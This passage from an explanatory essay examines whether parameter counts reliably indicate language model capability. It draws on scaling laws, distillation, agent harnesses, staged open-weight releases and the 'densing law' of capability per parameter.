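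Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, relies on this much more heavily. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that it writes about 150,000 tokens per task, compared with 37,000 for its predecessor. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests models independently and combines many benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index. Inkling 2 Small has 17 billion active parameters, 1.4 times as many as the older model, and writes four times as many tokens, so it does nearly six times as much arithmetic per task. It scored 31 on the index, 18 points more than the older model. Better training also contributed to that gain, and the two scores aren't enough to separate the effects.

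Repeated attempts are another way to use computation. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) includes results for several models on 69 tasks of speeding up programs for graphics chips. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, solved 55 of them in an average attempt and 62 at least once in four attempts. Someone who can check the results and keep one that works can therefore solve 62 with the same weights.

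The software around the model also matters. An agent harness is the program that turns a model's text into actions. It gives the model instructions and tools such as a file editor, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and determines when the job is finished.

Wang and Huang tested five harnesses in November 2026 with four open-weight models of 0.75, 1.9, 3.7 and 4.7 billion parameters. They gave every combination the same 18 tasks, each requiring the model to produce files, and a program scored the files from 0 to 1. Mingbird, a harness they wrote for small models, had the highest average at every size, leading the others by 0.075 to 0.819. Much of the difference came from runs in which the model produced none of the required files. This happened in 127 of 357 usable runs, 85 of which ended normally, as if the work were done. It happened in 6 percent of runs with Mingbird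 and 69 percent with the weakest harness. Removing just the Mingbird rule that blocks repeated actions lowered the smallest model's average by 0.41.

In an earlier set of runs on the same 18 tasks, the 4.7-billion-parameter model outscored a mixture-of-experts model with 35.5 billion parameters. The researchers concluded that parameter count doesn't rank models from different families by capability. The evidence is thin because the study used one computer and 18 tasks, and the researchers had built the winning harness themselves. Two of their four preregistered comparisons were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The larger model's 22.6-gigabyte file did not fit on the study's 8-gigabyte graphics card, so slow running may have hurt its score. It also had only about 3 billion active parameters, fewer than the model that beat it.

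Wang and Huang also cite a larger comparison by Zhao and colleagues, in which the choice among six harnesses changed one model's success rate on 100 programming tasks by up to 44 percentage points. A developer can test a model only with the harnesses that exist before release. Once the weights are public, users can switch to better ones for as long as copies of the model exist.

### Inkling 2, released from large to small

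Thinking Machines released the larger model first in its second generation, the reverse of GPT-2's order. Inkling 2 Small came out on November 5, 2026. Despite its name, it has 594 billion parameters, about 380 times as many as the largest GPT-2 and more than twice as many as the previous "Small". The company at first offered it only on its own servers, and planned to publish the weights a week later, after outside safety testing. Inkling 2 Mini followed 15 days after Small, with its weights public from the first day.

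The first generation had also started with the larger model. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) announced the 975-billion-parameter model on July 15, and the 276-billion-parameter Inkling-Small came out two weeks later. The larger model scored 41 on an older version of the Intelligence Index and Inkling-Small scored 40, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*.

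Thinking Machines stages its releases by level of access. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists steps such as a monitored service, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, and commits the company to widening access only when the evidence supports it. For the first Inkling models, the evidence came from safety tests and from comparison with open-weight models that people could already download, and parameter count was not one of the criteria.

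If the company had wanted to stage its releases by size, it would first have had to choose which parameter count to use. Small is larger than Mini on every count and also more capable. It solved 72.1 percent of the tasks on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, while Mini solved 48.2 percent. But Small is larger by 4.5 doublings in total parameters, 2.3 in active parameters, and 1.7 if Mini's loops are counted. The premise of spacing requires that the number of doublings predict the gain in capability, and these counts would give three different predictions.

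Comparisons with other models are harder, partly because the test results differ. Thinking Machines reports that Mini beats Qwen3.8-27B on several programming benchmarks, and Faisal (2026), in *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*, counts five. The company acknowledges that test setups varied between models and that Qwen is ahead on some other benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that both models scored 20 on an independent index. Mini generated 38 percent more tokens than Qwen on that index but used a little over a third of the computation. The index covers more than programming, so the tie doesn't rule out a lead in code.

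The disagreement is sharper over practical programming. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that the first independent test on real coding work ranked Mini below Qwen because Mini read the code but never edited a file. This is one early test, and the failure resembles the empty runs in Wang and Huang's study, so a different harness might prevent it.

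The independent index scores are enough to compare the two ways of counting. The older Inkling-Small's score is calculated by subtracting the 18-point gain that Artificial Analysis reported for its successor from the successor's score.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 594B | 17B | 31 |
| Inkling-Small (July) | 276B | 12B | 13 |
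| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 27B | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26.4B | 3.4B, or 5.4B with loops | 20 |

Ranking models by active parameters places Qwen3.8-27B above Inkling 2 Small, although Inkling 2 Small scores 11 points higher. Ranking by total parameters orders that pair correctly, but it places a 35.5-billion-parameter model above a 4.7-billion-parameter model that outscored it. Both rankings place the July Inkling-Small above Mini, although Mini scores 7 points higher. A rule admitting every model with fewer than 20 billion active parameters to the first stage would have admitted all three Inkling models in the table, including the most capable one, and excluded Qwen. The same limit on total parameters would have excluded all four.

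A developer can still work out who could run a model on their own machine by multiplying its total parameters by the bits per parameter. Mini runs offline on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, where nobody can monitor its use. Inkling 2 Small needs about 300 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter, so most people would have to rent hardware for it. A developer worried mainly about unmonitored use by many people would therefore hold Mini back longer, while one worried about what the most capable users could do would hold back Small.

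## How small models came to match larger ones

Inkling 2 Mini outperforms Inkling-Small, a model ten times its size and less than four months older. Results like this have three main causes. Developers train small models on far more text than they used to, choose that text more carefully, and also train them on the output of larger models. Extra text can help a small model outperform one a few times its size, but probably not one 35 times its size. Training on a larger model's output can close much wider gaps, and the small model's abilities may then come from a model that the developer is still withholding.

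### More text per parameter

For some years after GPT-2, developers spent most of their extra computing power on size and left the amount of training text roughly alone. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this was wasteful. The team, at the AI company DeepMind, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They described the pretraining loss of all of them with what is now the standard formula:

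L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for having trained on only D tokens. The constants A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations. For each parameter and token, making the prediction takes two operations and calculating the adjustment takes four. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer that doubles the model's size must therefore halve the training text. Hoffmann's team concluded that as the available computation grows, a developer should increase size and text at the same rate, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter.

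DeepMind's largest model at the time, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only about one token per parameter. DeepMind then used roughly the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion), on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0 percent for Gopher, and it did better in 51 of the subjects. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1 percent, compared with 54.4 percent for Gopher. DeepMind also used a better optimizer for Chinchilla and stored its weights more precisely during training, so the extra text doesn't account for all of the improvement.

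To show how far this can go, the table applies the formula to Gopher, Chinchilla and a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the third model would take about 22 percent more compute than Chinchilla. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

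| Model | Size and text penalties, published constants | Loss, published | Size and text penalties, corrected constants | Loss, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 280B on 300B tokens | 0.052 + 0.251 | 1.99 | 0.050 + 0.132 | 2.00 |
| 70B on 1.4T tokens | 0.083 + 0.163 | 1.94 | 0.081 + 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 8B on 15T tokens | 0.175 + 0.084 | 1.95 | 0.173 + 0.032 | 2.02 |

The corrections come from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, from Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI progress, recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts. The published constants fitted these runs badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which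 stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding the exponents for publication made the fit even worse. The corrected constants give a ratio of about 20.

Chinchilla has the lowest loss under either set of constants. The 8-billion-parameter model has a lower loss than Gopher under the published constants but a higher one under the corrected constants, where its size penalty of 0.173 is nearly as large as Gopher's two penalties combined. Even with unlimited text, its loss would level off at 1.99, barely below Gopher's and still above Chinchilla's. To match Gopher's loss, it would need around 450 trillion tokens, thirty times as many as in the example.

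These figures are rough. The corrected constants have wide margins of error, and 15 trillion tokens is thirty times as many as any model used to fit the formula was trained on. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla method's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated to runs with more compute. But a separate fit supports the corrected order. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimated the constants for a different collection of web text, and these give losses of 2.05 for Gopher's size and amount of training text, 2.02 for Chinchilla's and 2.07 for the 8-billion-parameter model's.

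Developers went well beyond 20 tokens per parameter anyway. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such models as deliberately overtrained and notes that 20 is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. An overtrained model keeps improving, though a larger model would have improved more for the same money. The developer recovers the money later because a smaller model does less arithmetic for every token it generates. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table costs a little more to train than Chinchilla but about a ninth as much to use.

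Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* finds that training tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. By August 2025, recent open-weight models had about 20 times Chinchilla's ratio. The underlying data, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, show an increase even between models of the same size. Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, had 29 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3-70B, released nine months later, had 214. Part of the overall growth comes from the spread of mixture-of-experts models, which have few active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 when all its parameters are counted.

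Small models have the highest ratios of training tokens to parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. All sizes were trained on the same text, so the extra text gives no reason to expect smaller Qwen3 models to outperform larger ones. But training on more text helps new small models catch up with older large ones, which undermines the premise that a parameter count indicates the same capability from one year to the next.

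The amount of training text can't explain the most extreme cases. Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.4 percent on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, without writing out its reasoning. Gopher, with 165 times as many parameters, had scored 60.0 percent on the original. The tests differ, and Qwen3-1.7B, unlike Gopher, was trained further after pretraining. But under the corrected constants, even unlimited text would leave a model the size of Qwen3-1.7B with a loss of 2.11, far above Gopher's 2.00, so other parts of the training recipe must also have improved.

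### Better text

A developer can get more out of each token by choosing or writing the text more carefully. Much of the web consists of advertisements, menus, spam and repeated pages. To filter it, a developer typically has people or a capable model grade a sample of documents, trains a small program to imitate the grades, runs that program over everything else, and drops or plays down whatever scores badly. Alibaba's team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by educational value, field, domain and safety. It then trained small test models on different selections to find out which mix worked best. (Labels for safety can also help a developer remove hazardous material, which weakens a model at particular harmful tasks without making it smaller.)

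Synthetic data is text that a model generates to train other models. Alibaba used its previous generation of models, Qwen2.5, to prepare training data for Qwen3. One model extracted text from PDF-like documents and another cleaned it up. The general model and its versions for mathematics and programming generated trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions with answers, and code. Pretraining began with 30 trillion tokens of general text and continued with about 5 trillion higher-quality tokens, which included a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic material.

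Microsoft's phi models made this approach well known from 2023 on. They scored well for their size, which Microsoft attributed to strict filtering and to synthetic text in the style of textbooks. A comparison by Epoch AI includes two later phi models, each with about 14 billion parameters. Phi-3 Medium, from April 2024, scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Phi-4 scored 57.5 percent eight months later. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the score rose from 54 to 71 percent. The models were nearly the same size, but Microsoft changed more than the training text between them, so better text may account for only part of the gain.

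Qwen2.5 is a cleaner comparison because its general and programming versions come in the same sizes but were trained on text about different subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the general version scored 63.7 percent at 14 billion parameters and 70 percent at 32 billion, while the programming version scored 55.6 and 64 percent. The 14-billion-parameter general model did about as well as a programming model more than twice its size.

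A proper experiment on text quality would train models of the same size on equal amounts of better and worse text. Comparing Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen3-32B comes fairly close, since they have the same developer, the same size and similar architectures. The scores in the table are for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. The table also includes the larger Qwen2.5-72B for comparison.

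| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.32 | 83.61 | 86.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 55.10 | 65.54 | 58.07 |
| GPQA (science) | 47.97 | 49.49 | 45.88 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 57.70 | 61.62 | 62.12 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 66.25 | 72.05 | 65.93 |
| MultiPL-E (programming) | 58.30 | 67.06 | 58.70 |

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* rates Qwen3-32B as comparable overall to Qwen2.5-72B, a model more than twice its size. Similarly, Qwen3-4B matched Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen3-14B matched Qwen2.5-32B. The improvement varied by benchmark. Qwen3-32B scored 10 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B on MMLU-Pro but almost the same on MMLU.

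The comparison is flawed because Alibaba also doubled the amount of training text, from 18 to 36 trillion tokens. Under the loss formula with the corrected constants, the extra text lowers a model's loss by 0.007, while going from 32 to 72 billion parameters lowers it by 0.026. The published constants give 0.014 and 0.026. Doubling the text would therefore have closed between a quarter and a half of the gap. Better text and other changes to the recipe probably closed the rest. This is only an estimate, since the constants come from DeepMind's recipe and much shorter training runs.

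Even with better training text, a large model will usually beat a small one trained on the same text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and others that found the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for high-quality text, so a developer with better text and a fixed budget should build a somewhat larger model.

### Learning from a larger model

Qwen2.5 generated some of the training text for Qwen3, so the newer model learned partly from the older one. Distillation does this systematically by training one model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. Developers can do this in several ways.

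One is to match the teacher's probabilities. Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that really came next. In distillation, the student and the teacher both read a passage, and the training algorithm compares the probabilities they give to every token in the vocabulary. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) the student's, the student's error at that point in the text is

Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v))

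which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose a passage ends with "the capital of Australia is". The teacher gives "Canberra" 90 percent, "Sydney" 8 percent and everything else 2 percent, and the student gives them 50, 45 and 5 percent. The error is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.08 · log(0.08/0.45) + 0.02 · log(0.02/0.05), or 0.37. The student learns from this that Canberra is right and also how plausible the alternatives are, which a single line of text could not have shown.

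A simpler way is to fine-tune the student on answers the teacher generates, as one would on text written by people. This passes on less information per token, but the developer needs only the teacher's output, so the student can come from another company and have a different vocabulary.

In either case the student studies good text. When it later writes for itself, it makes mistakes that the teacher would not have made, and then has to continue from situations it never saw in training. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the standard procedure:

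1. The student writes its own answer to a question.
2. At each token, the algorithm reads off the probabilities that the student and the teacher give for what comes next.
3. It adjusts the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The error is usually calculated with the two models swapped, as Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)). In the example it is 0.53, and the largest part comes from the 45 percent that the student gave to Sydney. The swap heavily penalises a student for assigning a high probability where the teacher assigns a low one.

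Developers often combine these methods. In *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student model first trained on 20,000 solutions generated by a 30-billion-parameter teacher. The student then generated four answers to each of 50,000 new questions, and the probabilities the teacher assigned to those answers were used to grade them.

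The main alternative to distillation for teaching a small model to reason is reinforcement learning, which needs no teacher. The model attempts problems with answers that a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this method for its reasoning model R1, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An early version made 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt counted in training according to

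advantage = (its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Pure reinforcement learning raised this version, which had 671 billion parameters with 37 billion active, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. DeepSeek had first tried the same method on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and they began to repeat themselves when their answers got longer. The small models may also have had less to learn from, because under the formula every advantage is zero if all 16 attempts at a question earn the same reward, and this happens more often to a model that rarely succeeds. DeepSeek did later get a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics to 22.3 percent, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary version.

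Distillation worked far better on small models than reinforcement learning without a teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, using no reinforcement learning. It also trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, which allows a direct comparison with the distilled model of the same size.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
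|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher (671B) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The distilled 32-billion-parameter model beat the model of the same size that had no teacher on every test, by 25.6 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter student also beat that model on AIME, though not on the other two tests. Even the smallest student beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on AIME by a wide margin. GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, so the students had the advantage of working through a problem at length before answering, which they had learned from R1.

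Among the four Qwen students, a larger model always did better than a smaller one, but the difference in size did not predict how much better. Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters, one doubling, added 14.2 points on AIME, while going from the 32-billion-parameter student to the teacher, 4.4 doublings in total parameters, added 7.2.

Alibaba compared the two methods' results and the computing time each required. It took a Qwen3-8B already trained on its teacher models' answers and trained it further with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and programming questions. The last column gives the computing time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.

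| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on everything, using a tenth of the computing time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to how much information each method provides. Reinforcement learning returns one reward for a whole attempt, however long it is, while a teacher gives feedback on every token. The comparison leaves out the computing time needed to make the teacher, which a company training only one small model would have to count.

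Alibaba also argues that distillation expands the range of problems the student can solve. With 64 attempts per problem, the student solved 93.3 percent of AIME 2024 problems at least once after distillation, up from 90.0 percent, and 86.7 percent of AIME 2025 problems, up from 83.3 percent. Reinforcement learning did not change either figure. But each year's competition has only 30 problems, so these gains amount to one extra problem per year, which is weak evidence. The improvement in single-attempt scores is much better supported.

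### How broad a student's abilities are

A sceptic could object that students do well only on what they trained for, so a high mathematics score reveals little about a small model's general ability. DeepSeek's smallest student supports this objection. Alibaba tested it on a wide range of tasks, and the table compares it with an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size and Alibaba's own distilled Qwen3-1.7B.

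| Test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 55.0 | 83.9 | 93.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 42.5 | 39.9 | 72.5 |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 47.8 | 14.0 | 56.6 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 53.3 | 27.1 | 68.1 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 9.0 | 4.5 | 43.1 |

DeepSeek's student is far better than the ordinary model at mathematics and worse at everything else here. Some of its mathematical skill may be narrow too. DeepSeek released its students before the 2025 AIME took place, so they can't have trained on those problems. In Alibaba's tests, R1 fell from 79.8 percent on the 2024 competition to 70.0 on the 2025 one, which suggests that the later problems were somewhat harder. The 8-billion-parameter Llama student fell further, from 50.4 to 27.8, but the 1.5-billion-parameter student lost only 6 points,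 so the students as a group don't show a clear pattern.

Qwen3-1.7B shows that a small distilled model can perform well across a wide range of tasks. Alibaba's teacher models covered more kinds of tasks than DeepSeek's and trained the student to produce both long reasoning and short direct answers. Qwen3-1.7B beat DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student on 18 of 22 benchmarks, including that year's new AIME problems, with about a fifth of the parameters. DeepSeek gave its student models only one round of fine-tuning, so their weak results outside mathematics probably reflect their training more than their size.

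Benchmarks can still overstate what small models can do. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on one gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. In Epoch AI's data, for example, Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond by 57.5 percent to 49. But GPT-4o had the higher rating on LMArena, 1,343 to 1,258. LMArena ratings come from people who compare two anonymous answers to their own question and vote for the better one. The gap in ratings means people would prefer GPT-4o's answer about 62 percent of the time.

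So the objection is a good reason to doubt claims that a small model equals a large one at every task. It is less reassuring about safety, because someone who wants to misuse a model for one task only needs it to be good at that task, and a small model distilled for that task can be.

### What a distilled model gives away

OpenAI trained its smallest GPT-2 model on web pages, so publishing it did not pass on any of the largest model's abilities. Publishing a small model that was distilled from a larger one may pass on some of the larger model's abilities. Thinking Machines, for example, published the weights of Inkling 2 Mini, which had learned from a larger internal model. Alibaba used the 32-billion and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models as teachers for the five smallest dense models and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and it published the whole family. If it had staged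 the release by size, the first models published would have been distilled from the ones it was holding back.

Ranking the Qwen3 models by size would still have put them roughly in order of capability, as it did with DeepSeek's Qwen students, and no student in DeepSeek's table equals its teacher. But delaying the larger model's release gives less protection, because publishing a student amounts to publishing part of the teacher's capability. How large a part varies by task. On AIME, DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student reached 87 percent of R1's score with 2 percent of R1's total parameters. A developer can't tell from the models' sizes how much of the teacher's capability it is releasing, but it can find out by testing both models on the same tasks.

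A small model can also become more capable after its release. Alibaba published Qwen2.5-32B in September 2024, and the version it had tuned for users scored 47 percent on GPQA Diamond. Four months later DeepSeek published a version of the same Qwen model trained on the outputs of R1, and this version scored 62 percent. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's version scored 41 on the Intelligence Index of the time, compared with 26 for Alibaba's. Both had the same number of parameters, and Alibaba had no say in DeepSeek's training. In the same month as DeepSeek's release, a team from Stanford and other institutions reached 59.6 percent on GPQA Diamond with another model of this size. Anyone who decides that a small open-weight model is safe to release is therefore also guessing what models will later be available to train it.

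Withholding the teacher's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because a student model can learn from the teacher's written answers alone. Even if a developer offers a large model only on its own servers, anyone who can collect enough of its output can use it as a teacher. The developer can watch for customers who do this and block them, which makes copying harder but not impossible. Staging a release by access therefore slows distillation, which staging by size is not designed to do.

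Small models can also help improve larger ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* proposes a method for training a student model that is larger or stronger than its teacher. The method compares the small teacher before and after reinforcement learning and trains the large student on the difference. If the method works widely, a developer that publishes a small reasoning model along with the version from before reinforcement learning gives others a way to improve their own larger models with little compute.

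Distillation also makes a limit on parameters easier to game, because a developer could train a large teacher in private and publish the best student that fits the limit. But somebody has to build the teacher first. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond what people can already do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Parameter count is therefore a better guide to which models gain a new ability first than to which models have it a few months later.

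## Capability per parameter, and the exception of stored facts

Small models have caught up with larger ones at a fairly steady rate. Researchers measure this with capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a given model's score, divided by the given model's own parameter count. The highest density among open-weight models has doubled about every three and a half months on common benchmarks. Density measured on obscure facts has barely increased, because a model has to store such facts in its weights and each parameter holds only a few bits.

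### How to calculate density

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring a model's density, which is its effective size divided by its actual parameter count. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to score as well. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has an effective size of 12 billion and a density of 3.

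To find a model's effective size, one needs a curve that gives the reference model's score at any size. The researchers could afford to train only small reference models, and most of those did no better than guessing on the benchmarks. They therefore went through the loss:

1. They trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens of text per parameter. For each model they measured how improbable it found a correct worked answer, given the question. They fitted these losses with a formula like Chinchilla's, loss = a/N^α + b/D^β.
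2. They took larger models from their own MiniCPM-3 series, including unfinished versions saved during training, and fitted an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a benchmark score. The curve is flat near the score for guessing and flat again near the highest possible score.
3. For any other model, they used the S-shaped curve in reverse to turn its score into a loss, and then solved the formula for N, assuming that the reference model trains on D₀ = 1 trillion tokens:

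effective size = ((loss − b/D₀^β) / a)^(−1/α)

4. They divided the effective size by the model's actual size to get its density.

Solving for N magnifies small errors. In the corrected Chinchilla formula α is about 0.35, so a 10 percent reduction in the size penalty raises the effective size by 35 percent. If a model's loss falls below b/D₀^β, no reference model of any size could match it, and the formula has no solution. Scores close to the maximum also magnify errors, because on the flat part of the S-shaped curve a tiny difference in score corresponds to a large difference in loss. Density can therefore show that one model is several times as efficient as another, but it is unreliable for measuring small differences.

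### The doubling time

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open-weight base models. Meta's Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1. By 2024 the best models, such as Google's Gemma-2-9B and the team's own MiniCPM-3-4B, had reached about 3. The researchers fitted a line to the highest densities:

ln(ρmax) = At + B

ρmax is the highest density so far, t is the number of days since Llama-1's release, and A is about 0.007. Density doubles whenever At grows by ln 2, so the doubling time is 0.693/0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. (With the less rounded value of 0.0073 it is 95 days.) *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a longer version in November 2025. It covers 51 models up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*.

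If capability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, it grows about 11-fold in a year. Had a regulator or developer capped an early release stage at 10 billion parameters, the best models under the cap a year later would have matched what took about 110 billion parameters when it was set. At this rate, the premise of stability, that a parameter count indicates the same capability next year as now, fails badly.

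The trend describes only the best models, and many new ones fall well below it. Llama-3.1-405B was among the most capable open-weight models of 2024 without being among the densest. Xiao and colleagues also found that most small models made by pruning or distilling a larger one had a lower density than the original. This is compatible with DeepSeek's and Alibaba's success with distillation, because a student with a quarter of its teacher's parameters can be very capable for its size and still have less than a quarter of its teacher's effective size. The study also left out post-training and long reasoning, which accounted for much of those students' gains.

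There are good reasons to doubt the exact rate. The researchers used their own models as the reference, and those models are also among the ones that set the trend. They acknowledge that some developers tune their models to benchmarks or train on material that resembles the test questions, which inflates measured density. The doubling time also isn't constant, since they found slower growth in an earlier period, with A at 0.0048, when they used MMLU scores alone.

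A deeper objection is that density may rise mainly because developers use more compute to train models of the same size. By a rough estimate from the corrected Chinchilla formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens instead of 1 trillion would have an effective size of 23 billion parameters. Its density would rise from 1 to 2.9 with no other improvement in the recipe. That is a large increase, but far short of the thirtyfold rise since Llama-1.

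*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 7,000 models and checkpoints from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score developers can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. Score limits estimated from earlier models still held for later ones on four of six benchmarks, while the limit for mathematics kept rising. On those four benchmarks, much of the apparent growth in capability per parameter could therefore come from increased compute. For a limit on parameters, the explanation doesn't matter, since small models get better either way.

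### Matching GPT-2 with fewer parameters

A simple version of the density calculation uses GPT-2 as the reference. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a compact open-source program for training a chatbot from scratch. He compares its models with the largest GPT-2 on CORE, which combines results from 22 benchmarks into one score, with 0 equivalent to guessing and 1 perfect. GPT-2 scores 0.2565. In January 2026, a 24-layer nanochat model scored 0.2585, according to the project's documentation on Mintlify.

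The run used 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations and 12 tokens of text per parameter. Training takes about 6ND operations, so the parameter count N follows from

6 · N · 12N = 4.33 × 10¹⁹

which gives about 780 million. GPT-2 has 1,558 million, so the ratio is 2.0. An earlier nanochat model with 561 million parameters reached only 0.2219, according to its model card on Hugging Face.

Even this small advantage depends on what counts as a parameter. The newer model contains large lookup tables, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary and feed that list into every second layer. They need almost no arithmetic, so the calculation above misses them. Wang (2026), in *Nanochat*, puts them at about 55 percent of the model's parameters. Counting them roughly doubles the model's size and brings it close to GPT-2's.

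Karpathy was trying to save time and money, not to make the model smaller, so a ratio of 2 after seven years doesn't refute the density trend. Willison (2026) quotes his estimate that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while the nanochat run took three hours and cost about $73. Twelve tokens per parameter is very little by current standards, and a developer that wanted the smallest model that could match GPT-2 would train a smaller one for much longer.

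SmolLM2, a series of very small models from Hugging Face, takes that approach. Its 360-million-parameter model would bring the ratio to 4.3 if it matched GPT-2. The model scores 54.5 percent on HellaSwag and 53.0 percent on ARC, according to Hugging Face's *SmolLM2 360M Instruct*. But Hugging Face reports separate benchmarks instead of CORE, so these scores don't show whether the model matches GPT-2.

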